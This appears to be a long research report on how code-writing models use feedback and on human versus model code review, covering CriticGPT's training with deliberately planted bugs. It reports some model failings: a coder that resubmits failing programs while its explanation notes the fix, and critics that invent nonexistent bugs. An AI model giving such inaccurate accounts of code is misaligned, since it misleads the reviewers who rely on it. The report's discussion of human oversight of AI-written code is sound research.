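Recent and larger models can gain far more from feedback than from fresh attempts. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave coders up to five attempts at each task under three conditions. In the first, every attempt was fresh. In the second, the coder saw its earlier programs and a message that they had failed. In the third, it also saw up to two failed tests, with the expected and actual outputs. The table shows the share of 40 HumanEval Pro tasks solved within five attempts. In each task, the coder has to write a simple function and then a harder one that builds on it.

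| Coder | Fresh attempts | Told only that it failed | Shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

For all four coders, seeing the failed tests raised the share of solved tasks by 13 to 64 percentage points over fresh attempts, both here and on 45 tasks from a similar set, MBPP Pro. Being told only that the program had failed helped Sonnet by 17 to 26 points and Gemini by 8 to 10, but made little difference to the other two. İşcan's tiny models did worse when they saw their failed programs, so the harm from showing a coder its failed program may disappear as coders improve.

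These gains probably overstate how much the coders learned about their own mistakes. The failed tests came from the same set that decided success, and they revealed expected outputs. Yen and colleagues excluded 15 of their original 100 tasks because the tests called a function that the task never named. They note that other defects may remain, and if so, the failed tests could have helped by supplying details missing from the specification.

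They also tested written critiques, on tasks that required specialist knowledge outside programming. For each task, they counted the requirements that a model's first answer missed and measured how many of these its best later answer met. The model met 36.5% of them with fresh attempts alone, and only 36.8% with critiques from a model that did not know the grading criteria. With critiques from a model that knew the criteria, it met 73.8%. As in *FeedbackEval*, a written critique was valuable when the critic knew what a correct answer required.

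### Coders that do not act on feedback

On HumanEval Pro, the four coders were within 11 points of one another on fresh attempts but 52 points apart when given failed tests. This is partly because some coders resubmitted the same program. Yen and colleagues found that 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of the program that had just failed, so it wasted about half of its extra attempts. The share of copies was 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and zero for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

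In one task, the program had to detect whether any of several bank accounts fell below zero. The tests called a function named `any_account_below_zero`, but the task did not mention that name, so a coder could learn it only from the feedback. Sonnet renamed its function on the second attempt and passed. Qwen submitted the same program on its first three attempts. On its fourth, it pointed out the mismatch in its explanation but kept the old name in the code, and on its fifth it went back to the original program.

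A revision can ignore feedback without being an exact copy of the previous attempt. Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to compare 842 revisions, from programming and other tasks, with the feedback that preceded them. It labelled 44% of the revisions as following all of the feedback, 34% as following some of it and 22% as following none. Those that followed none almost never succeeded. The percentages are only a rough guide for code, because most of the revisions came from tasks other than programming and a second model's labels matched the first's 80% of the time.

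Models also repeated wrong answers in the reasoning tasks of Jiang and colleagues. Making the models' output more random and telling them not to repeat failed answers both improved accuracy, but the models still fell short of what the feedback should have made possible. The researchers found that neither overconfidence nor familiarity with the data explained the problem.

It is not clear whether weaker models generally gain less from feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions on general tasks made with and without the text of the feedback. On 1,000 naturalistic examples, a larger model resolved 70% of the issues without the feedback and 89% with it, while a smaller model resolved 26% and 53%. The smaller model gained more, perhaps because it had more room to improve. Most of the larger model's successful revisions would probably have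 happened without the feedback, so a study that lacked this control could greatly overstate how much the feedback helped.

### Does naming the faulty line help?

The evidence suggests that naming the exact faulty line in a review comment adds little once the coder can see the right file. In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) gave GPT-5-mini all 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, each with the original description of the problem. They took the fault locations from the developers' own fixes, so the locations were as accurate as possible.

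The model fixed 18 bugs when given no code, 281 when given the files that needed changing, and 282 when given those files with the exact lines marked. Marking the faulty functions or classes instead of the lines raised the total to 295.

The experiment included 12 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they marked the exact lines. Marking them increased the number of fixes in seven pairs and reduced it in five, for a net change of zero. The model fixed 317 bugs with the best prompt, which included the lines along with other relevant files and functions. It fixed 308 with the same prompt without the lines. The model made only one attempt per bug with each prompt, so a difference of nine could easily be chance.

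Test results seem more useful than line numbers. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the faulty function with either the lines to fix or the errors from the tests. The lines helped less than the test errors for almost every combination of model and programming language. In PHP, adding the lines lowered the accuracy of four of the six models.

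Giving the model a more precise location can even hinder a repair. *RGFL* (2026), which presents a system for locating bugs, examined 209 SWE-bench bugs that the system had failed to fix. In 70 cases where the system had found the right file but the wrong part of it, supplying the correct functions or classes still did not lead to a fix. Giving the model only the correct files sometimes worked better, which suggests that the narrower selection had left out information it needed.

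None of these experiments compares a line number with a general written criticism of the same program, so they do not show which is better. They do fit the results of Shi and colleagues, whose coding agents gained little from correct locations but could gain more from a description of the cause. A failed test shows what the program should have done, and coders that can already find the right place to edit seem to need that information more than a line number.

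## Do human programmers still diagnose bugs better than models?

In a 2023 experiment by Olausson and colleagues, GPT-4's repairs succeeded 52.6% of the time when people diagnosed the bugs, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 diagnosed them itself. Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage for human feedback that year, but they used the feedback to train a coding model instead of showing it to the model with each task.

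### Training a coder on human feedback

Chen and colleagues call their method imitation learning from language feedback. The coder learns from repaired versions of its own failed programs:

1. The coder writes programs for each task, and the researchers keep the ones that fail the tests.
2. A person writes feedback on one failing program, saying what is wrong and how to fix it.
3. A second model, the refiner, uses the feedback to write repaired versions.
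4. The researchers run the tests again and discard the repairs that fail.
5. They fine-tune the coder on the repairs that pass, which means training it further to write those programs from the task description alone.

After this training, the coder needs no feedback on new tasks.

The coder was CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, and the tasks came from MBPP. The refiner was a copy of this model that the researchers trained on 44 failed programs with human-written feedback and repairs. It then produced a passing repair for 61% of 128 other tasks that the original coder had failed in all 30 attempts. This gave the researchers 78 programs for the final step.

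They compared several sources of training data on 100 separate tasks. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model in the GPT-3.5 family, replaced the people in two of the comparisons.

| Training data for the coder | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Refiner's repairs, from human feedback | 36% | 68% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% | 68% |
| MBPP's own reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
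| InstructGPT's repairs, from its own feedback (one example in the prompt) | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT's repairs, from its own feedback (two examples in the prompt) | 25% | 59% |

Human feedback led to a gain of 10 percentage points, while InstructGPT's led to no gain or a loss. However, InstructGPT also wrote the repairs in its part of the experiment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback. The tests removed failing repairs in both cases, and InstructGPT's repairs were often correct even when its feedback was wrong.

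The reference solutions were poor training data even though they were correct. Chen and colleagues suspect that they were too unlike the programs the coder would normally write. InstructGPT's repairs may have had the same problem, regardless of how good its feedback was.

### What the contractors wrote

The researchers ran a better test of the feedback itself before the refiner was trained. They gave the original coder its failed programs with human feedback, then repeated the test with the feedback shuffled between programs. Pass@10 fell from 13.8% to 4.0% and pass@1 from 2.0% to 0.4%, so the coder was clearly using the content of the comments. The size of the benefit is less clear, because a comment about the wrong program may do harm and the researchers did not test the same prompt without any comment.

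They also read 50 comments from each source. The human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average, and InstructGPT's addressed 1.1. Across the full sets, human comments averaged 69 words and InstructGPT's averaged 24. Although every program had failed its tests, InstructGPT found nothing to fix in 14% of its comments, and another 8% were unrelated to the program.

One task was to add to each tuple (a fixed list of values) the number of times it occurred. The program put the whole tuple inside a new pair instead of adding the count to its values. The human commenter explained that the program needed to unpack the tuple. InstructGPT's comment was, "The function works as intended."

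The refiner's pass rate fell as the number of bugs in the feedback rose, and Chen and colleagues suggest giving the refiner one correction at a time. But programs with several bugs are probably harder to repair anyway, so the length of the feedback may not have caused the drop.

The human feedback came from contractors hired through Surge AI, which supplies human-written data for training models. For each task, they saw up to ten failing programs and chose one that looked easy to correct. They could suggest a fix in words but could not write whole lines of code. The researchers then discarded any example with incorrect feedback, a failing repair or very extensive edits. This filtering probably made the human feedback look more reliable than it would have otherwise.

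Each example cost $23 and took 27 minutes on average, including the time to choose the program and write a repair.

Nobody appears to have repeated either 2023 experiment with human feedback and current models. The "expert" feedback that Dai and colleagues tested came from a model. More recent evidence comes mostly from code review, where the reviewer has to find a bug as well as explain it.

The people in these studies also differ in what they know. A contractor may be a competent programmer but have no particular interest in the program. By 2024, OpenAI's trained critic, CriticGPT, was catching more bugs than paid contractors. An experienced developer has seen many similar faults before. A maintainer, who looks after a project over the long term, also knows its conventions, its users and the reasons for past decisions.

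### Experienced developers with a model's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether a model's review helps experienced developers find more problems. They recruited 29 developers with professional experience and an average of 11 years of programming. The developers reviewed unfamiliar Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. Across 12 programs, the researchers had planted 48 issues, including logic errors, duplicated code and misleading documentation.

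Developers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by GPT-4. In a third condition, they received a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this review and had GPT-4 rephrase it, but told the developers that a model had produced it. Each condition had 24 reviews.

| | No review supplied | GPT-4's review | Review with every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
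| Issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Total time (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who were given GPT-4's review reported more issues but found no more of the planted ones. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, and most of the extra issues were minor. Two developers who took no part in the reviews rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional issues that unaided developers found 1.8, and GPT-4's additional issues 1.6. In one program, GPT-4 missed a serious bug that made a conversion to hexadecimal use base 8 instead of 16.

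GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers who received them found few of the issues it had missed. They also concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. Across the 24 reviews in each condition, unaided developers commented on 484 different lines, while developers with GPT-4's review commented on 371. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers the model's review only after they have finished their own.

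The supplied reviews saved no time, even when complete, because the developers still had to read and check them. The extra minutes in the table were not statistically significant.

The finding about severe issues is less certain than it sounds. The researchers treated the planted issues as the severe ones, but most of these issues concerned the code's structure or documentation rather than its behaviour. They also acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect some effects.

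The study allows a rough comparison between people and a model, although that was not its purpose. Unaided developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues, and GPT-4, given a one-sentence request, found an average of 42%. Experienced developers who were new to the code therefore had at most a modest lead over a model that is now several generations old.

### Comments from a project's own reviewers

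The recent experiment that comes closest to repeating the 2023 work uses comments from real projects. For *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) collected human comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base that other developers review before accepting. They used a language model to help select comments about problems that a test could check, and turned 481 of these comments into tests that failed on the original code and passed once someone had addressed the comment.

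A coding agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, received each human comment and tried to revise the code without seeing the test. It succeeded for 234 of the 481 comments, or 49%. The researchers used only those 234 to evaluate four automated review tools. Each tool reviewed the pull requests, and the same agent revised the code in response.

Claude Code's reviews led to the required change in 32.1% of cases, Devin's in 24.8%, PR-Agent's in 23.1% and Codex's in 20.1%. At least one of the four succeeded in 41.5% of cases.

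Human comments score 100% on the same cases only because the researchers kept just the cases where those comments worked. On all 481 comments, the human score was 49%. Claude Code's reviews succeeded in 75 of the 234 cases they kept, so its score on the full set could be anywhere from 16% to 67%, depending on how its reviews would have done on the discarded cases. A score near the top of that range is unlikely, because even a comment describing the exact problem had failed in those cases.

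The tests also favour the human reviewers by checking for what they requested. In one pull request, a database field could hold only 200 characters. The human reviewer proposed a field type with no such limit. Claude Code's review identified the same limit but suggested the weaker remedy of raising or documenting it, and the resulting revision failed the test.

In other cases, the tools raised different problems. Zhang and colleagues read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84% of them useful. The tools commented more often on unusual inputs and tests, and less often on design, documentation and maintainability. A reviewer on one project asked for the code to detect the Colab programming environment the way existing code already did. A maintainer would know this convention, but a tool would struggle to infer it from the proposed change alone.

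### Bugs that reviewers caught and bugs they missed

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) does not use human comments as the only standard. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request introduced a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. In about half of them, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the project accepted the change. In the rest, someone reported the bug only after the change was accepted.

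The review agent can search the project and run code, but it isn't told that the change contains a bug. It ranks its findings by severity, and three language models judge whether any of the top five matches the known bug.

| Model behind the review agent | Bugs that human reviewers had caught | Bugs that had got through review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
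| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

Opus 5 found 71.9% of all the bugs, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Yang and colleagues put human reviewers at 50%, but only because half of the bugs they selected were ones that people had caught. They also report that people and the best agent would together find 82.1%, which is the average of 100% for the bugs people had caught and 64.2% for those they had missed. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether people or models are better reviewers overall.

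The benchmark shows that human reviewers and Opus 5 each find bugs that the other misses. Opus 5 found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that had got past human reviewers, and missed a fifth of those that people had caught. The benchmark does not count false alarms, so it cannot show how much time developers would lose checking them.

Yang and colleagues also found that people had higher odds of catching maintainability problems, while agents had higher odds of catching severe bugs and reliability failures. The result for severe bugs may partly reflect how the bugs were selected, because a severe bug that gets through review is more likely than a minor one to be reported and fixed later.

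The agents' performance fell by as much as 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two private code bases at one large company. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. This difference explained about 20% of the drop. Another possible reason is that the models were trained on some of the open-source projects, whereas the private code was certainly new to them.

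When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across six leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one pull request to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both said it worked as intended. Running the code might have exposed some errors of this kind, but agents spent only 8% of their turns doing so.

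### Which bugs maintainers fix

Maintainers may also know better than models which bugs matter to a project. For *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of 20 open-source projects from January 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs in them that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The researchers then had agents search the same snapshots for bugs.

The best agent found 20.8% of the bugs that the maintainers had fixed. At most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched one of those bugs, but about 85% of the findings checked were valid. A panel of language models did most of the checking, and it agreed with a human grader in 93% of the cases where both reached a verdict.

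Local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or a wrong comparison, made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle a kind of input it was supposed to support (18% of fixes, compared with 8% of the agents' findings). Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs that agents reported would still be unfixed after ten years.

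This does not show that maintainers are better at diagnosis, because users had 18 months to run into failures and report them to the maintainers, whereas each agent had a few hours with the code. The mismatch does suggest that an agent's list of real bugs is a poor guide to what a project needs to fix first.

Developers also act on human suggestions much more often than on agents' suggestions. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code changes that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of those that agents suggested. The code also grew more in size and complexity when developers adopted agents' suggestions than when they adopted human ones.

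Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality, because a developer can ignore a correct suggestion from a bot more easily than one from a colleague. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an agent started ended with its first comment. The data end in November 2025, before the rapid improvement in bug detection that Yang and colleagues measured.

### Is human review still needed?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that most changes no longer need human review because agents can now find defects, enforce standards and explain code to a team more cheaply than people can. The paper presents no new data. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their time on review, and the queue grows as agents write more code. Monperrus expects people who must review it all to approve changes that merely look right, which gives a false sense of safety.

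The evidence that agents can find defects is weaker than Monperrus's argument requires. Monperrus relies partly on high scores on SWE-bench, where agents fix problems that someone has already reported. Finding an unreported problem is a different task, as the results of Paina and colleagues show. Opus 5's results on CRBugBench, published after Monperrus's paper, support the argument better, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the bugs.

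Monperrus accepts that agents can miss defects and proposes requiring several independent agents, perhaps running different models, to agree before a change goes through. This safeguard can fail, as in the Selenium example, where every model accepted the same misleading description. Yang and colleagues also tried pooling reviews from three different models. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol alone, the pooled reviews found 1.2 percentage points more of the bugs that people had caught and 3.8 points more of those that had got past them.

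It is harder to establish whether people are already approving agents' code without reading it properly. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that over half of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human-written ones. However, for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it, compared with 21.5% for human-written code.

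Agarwal and colleagues warn that the conclusion depends on how one counts that developer. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites evidence that the humans involved often steer the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. None of these figures measure how carefully anyone read the code.

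Other researchers want to make human review easier instead of replacing it. Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, held workshops with 17 practitioners who had reviewed large changes written by models. Participants cast 12 of their 17 votes for the most dangerous problems on problems of trust. A reviewer cannot question a model about its intentions as they would a colleague, and the model presents risky and routine code with the same confidence.

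The researchers designed a tool that marks the riskier files and lines so that reviewers know where to look first. In a survey of 43 practitioners, 63% expected it to reduce their effort, but they had only watched an animated demonstration. Marking some lines as risky could also draw reviewers' attention away from faults elsewhere, as GPT-4's reviews seem to have done to the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study.

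*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a Swedish company in which developers generally preferred reviews that began with the model's comments to reviews in which they asked the model for help when they wanted it. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

Monperrus disagrees with Yang and colleagues less than the title of his paper suggests. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code. Yang and colleagues would let agents work without human review only on narrow changes with minor consequences. They disagree mainly about the large middle group of ordinary features and bug fixes, which Monperrus would leave to agents.

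In CRBugBench, agents had about half the odds of finding a new bug in a bug fix as in a change that added a feature, after adjusting for size and other differences, so bug fixes are a doubtful candidate for agent review. Agents also did worse on large changes and on bugs that depended on code elsewhere in the project. A team can measure a change's size before assigning a reviewer, but it can't know in advance whether the change contains a bug that depends on other code.

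## How was CriticGPT trained, and what does it show about model critics?

CriticGPT is a language model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes its training and compares its critiques with those of paid contractors. CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT it reviewed both belonged to the GPT-4 family, so the results show what a critic could do in mid-2024.

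OpenAI wanted a critic to help the people who train its models. ChatGPT learns partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works only if people can tell which answer is better, and according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that was becoming harder as ChatGPT's mistakes became subtler. A critic could point out faults that these people would otherwise miss, as OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) had reported for summaries.

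CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, then writes a critique that quotes parts of the answer and comments on each. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT warned that a user could get around this check with a similarly named directory. For instance, a file in `/safedir2` would pass. It also warned about symbolic links, which are directory entries that lead to a file stored elsewhere.

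### From planted bugs to a trained critic

Most of the training data came from bugs that people had put into the code on purpose, which McAleese and colleagues call tampering. The full process had five steps:

1. A contractor edits an answer from ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review.
2. The same contractor rates four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is the contractor's own description.
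3. The researchers train a reward model, which learns to predict how the contractors would rank critiques.
4. They train the critic with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The critic writes critiques, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the critic to make high-scoring critiques more likely.
5. When the critic is in use, a search procedure generates many critiques and picks one with the help of the reward model.

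In one case, a user had asked for a function that makes n empty lists. ChatGPT's code created n separate lists. The contractor replaced that code with `[[]] * n`, which creates one list and refers to it n times. The output looks the same at first, but adding an item to one list adds it to all of them.

The researchers wanted bugs that a critic could miss, so they gave the contractors access to one and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to find. The researchers updated the critic twice during the project, so contractors tested some bugs against ChatGPT and others against an early CriticGPT.

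Contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any other clear and severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick (a trivial complaint) or a problem that did not exist. They also gave an overall rating, which the reward model learned to predict. The forms did not show who had written each critique, but contractors presumably recognised their own descriptions, which they usually rated higher than an independent rater did.

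### Why plant bugs?

A contractor comparing two critiques of an ordinary program has to know what is wrong with the program. An obscure claim may be hard to check, and the contractor may miss a serious bug that neither critique mentions. Many ordinary programs also have no serious bug, so the critic learns little about finding one from critiques of them.

A contractor who has planted a bug knows one of the problems that a critique should find. For the function that makes n lists, one critique complained only that the name `n_lists` was not very descriptive. However well written that critique was, the contractor could see at once that it had missed the planted bug, the shared list.

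Even experts find it difficult to judge a critique without this help. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's later work, CriticGPT developer Trębacz said that very experienced engineers hired to evaluate review comments still struggled to tell whether a comment was correct when the code was not their own.

The ratings support using planted bugs. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned a known bug than on any other question. They often disagreed about which critique was better overall when the critiques were of ordinary low-rated answers, but they agreed significantly more often when the code contained a planted bug and they had a description of it. The two sets of comparisons differed in both the code and the information raters had, so they don't show how much the description alone helped.

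McAleese and colleagues also trained some critics only on critiques of unaltered code, and these did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that less consistent ratings produced a worse reward model. That is plausible, but removing the planted bugs also left fewer training programs with a serious fault, which could have had the same effect. The evidence is weaker than for the main results because GPT-4 rather than people did the evaluation.

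The researchers worried that planted bugs might have an obvious giveaway, such as a change in style, so they trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled. Larger models did better, but their verdicts did not predict well what a critic would find. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A model's verdict on a program can therefore be wrong even when a similar model can explain the fault.

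### Are planted bugs realistic?

The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find than the natural bugs in the study, which were ChatGPT's own errors that an earlier contractor had already caught. The training also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so its critiques partly reflected the kinds of bugs contractors think of when asked to break a program.

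*RTLReviewBench* (2026) compares how often models miss real and planted bugs in code that describes computer hardware. Twelve models reviewed the same designs with each kind of bug. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs made by other models, but only 9 of 504 planted ones. However, these planted bugs were single small changes, such as a swapped operator. OpenAI's contractors were trying to get bugs past a critic, so theirs were probably much harder to find.

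Planted bugs can also look natural. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a controlled study in which experts judged whether each bug had occurred naturally or been inserted by a model. There was no evidence that the experts could reliably tell the difference. But even if each bug looks realistic, a set of bugs can still contain the wrong mix of types, as CriticGPT's training data did.

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the bugs, since these might be closer to the errors that models really make. *BugPilot* (2025) tested a similar idea with a coding agent built on Claude Sonnet 4. The bugs that the agent introduced deliberately lacked variety and were usually far simpler than real ones. It produced harder bugs by accident, when it tried to add a feature and broke something else. Nobody can describe an accidental bug in advance, as OpenAI's contractors did with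 the bugs they planted, but *BugPilot* records which tests fail because of it. Raters could use those tests as a reference in place of a description, at least for bugs that a test can detect.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT's comments correct more often but also reduced their number, and CriticGPT could miss problems that ChatGPT mentioned. McAleese and colleagues therefore developed Force Sampling Beam Search, a search procedure that produces longer critiques without retraining the critic.

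The procedure relies on the format of the critiques, in which every comment follows a quotation from the answer. If the researchers add the marker that opens a quotation, the model has to choose another piece of code and comment on it. The search then runs as follows:

1. Open a quotation and have the critic write four different critiques from that point.
2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best two.
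3. Reopen each of these two with a new quotation, and have the critic write four continuations of each.
4. Keep the best two of the eight results and continue in the same way, for four rounds in total.
5. Choose the final critique from all those generated in any round.

The first round produces four critiques and each of the other three produces eight, which makes 28. In general, with n samples from each starting point, k critiques kept after each round and d rounds, the number of candidates is

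n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28

The winner is the candidate with the highest value of

reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted sections

The length modifier sets how much an extra comment is worth. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward model score of 1.0, and a longer one with four comments scores 0.7 because two of its comments are doubtful. With a modifier of 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 1.1. With a modifier of 0.2, the longer one wins by 1.5 to 1.4. (These numbers are invented.)

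The researchers tried four values of the modifier, which gave critiques averaging two, three, four or five quoted sections. Unless they say otherwise, "CriticGPT" in their results means the version that averages four sections.

Using the search and reward model with ChatGPT also improved its critiques, so some of CriticGPT's advantage over ordinary ChatGPT comes from choosing among 28 candidates. CriticGPT still offered a wider range of good trade-offs between critique length and accuracy.

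### Better reviews than contractors wrote

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on two sets of programs. One contained planted bugs that they had kept out of the training data. The other contained natural bugs, meaning errors that ChatGPT had made and an earlier contractor had pointed out.

Contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT wrote the human critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of tasks. Contractors from the same group then compared the critiques without knowing who had written them, and nobody rated their own.

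On planted bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The researchers summarised these preferences with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. If critics A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that a contractor prefers A's critique is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

When two critics have equal Elo scores, each has a 50% chance of having its critique preferred, and a lead of about 240 points raises that chance to 80%. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human contractors did.

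The advantage was smaller on natural bugs:

| Comparison on natural bugs | Win rate | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against contractors | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractors helped by CriticGPT against contractors alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The intervals are narrower than the usual 95% ones. A 95% interval for CriticGPT's win rate against contractors would run from about 58% to 67%, still clearly above half. The paper's abstract and OpenAI's announcement both give a figure of 63%, but the abstract uses it for the comparison with contractors and the announcement uses it for the comparison with ChatGPT.

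CriticGPT probably did better on planted bugs because they resembled its training data. The set of natural bugs also favoured human reviewers because it included only errors that a person had already found.

The researchers read some of the human critiques to see why they did worse. They think the main reason was that contractors made fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example) and the difficulty of some bugs. They say it is surely possible to find people who could outperform the models. CriticGPT beat the reviewers OpenAI was using, which mattered for the company's purposes, but this is weak evidence of how it would compare with experts or a project's maintainers.

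These results seem to contradict those of Olausson and colleagues, whose human participants diagnosed GPT-4's bugs better than GPT-4 did, but the two experiments gave people different tasks. Olausson's participants knew that each program had failed its tests and had to explain one failure well enough for GPT-4 to fix it. OpenAI's contractors had to look for every important problem in a program, and a long list of comments helps more with that. Unlike the GPT-4 in the earlier experiment, CriticGPT had also been trained to write critiques.

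McAleese and colleagues estimate that this training improved the critic as much as using about 30 times more compute in pre-training would have. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The comparisons with contractors did not include a model pre-trained with that much compute, so the figure is best read as a rough estimate.

ChatGPT had received more data and compute after pre-training than CriticGPT, which complicates comparing the two. For a fairer test, the researchers trained another version of ChatGPT on a scale closer to CriticGPT's. Even without the search procedure, CriticGPT commented on natural bugs more accurately than this version and missed fewer serious problems. This is the best evidence that the critique data themselves made a difference.

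### Finding more bugs and inventing more

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention a given bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or a problem that doesn't exist. Throughout the project, McAleese and colleagues saw that critics that invented more problems also caught more of the real ones.

CriticGPT's review of the `/safedir` program identified a real security flaw, but it also warned that opening a file in read-only mode could create "unintended vulnerabilities", although the task was only to return the file. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the review overstated some issues. They also say that at least one of CriticGPT's comments on an encryption program described a bug that did not exist. They don't say which comment, and a reader who doesn't know the encryption library would struggle to tell.

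This trade-off is between precision, the share of a critic's claims that are true, and recall, the share of real bugs that it finds. The length modifier moves CriticGPT along the trade-off by adding or removing comments. At a given level of comprehensiveness, CriticGPT with search made fewer spurious claims than ChatGPT, so training and search improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it. The researchers describe the rate of nitpicks and invented bugs as still quite high.

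Human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented problems than either model's, so the researchers tried combining human reviewers with CriticGPT. They gave some contractors a review form that already contained CriticGPT's critique. The contractors could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own.

These teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems. At the same level of comprehensiveness, the teams made fewer spurious claims than the models did at any setting. In the overall ratings, however, teams beat unaided contractors by about the same margin as CriticGPT alone did.

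The contractors mainly filtered the critic's comments. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, but less often added one. People do not always filter much, since the developers who received GPT-4's reviews in Tufano and colleagues' study kept most of its points. A person editing a critic's comments can remove the false claims they recognise, but cannot be relied on to find what the critic overlooked.

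Later models show the same trade-off. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), which tests how well models review proposed changes to real projects, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek found more problems than Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o but also invented more. The average rate of invented problems ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for Llama. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI accepted lower recall in its later code reviewer to reduce false alarms.

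The best balance depends on who reads the critique and how serious a mistake would be. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Finding out would have meant running the whole RLHF process separately for each setting, which was too expensive.

### Do critiques help people judge answers?

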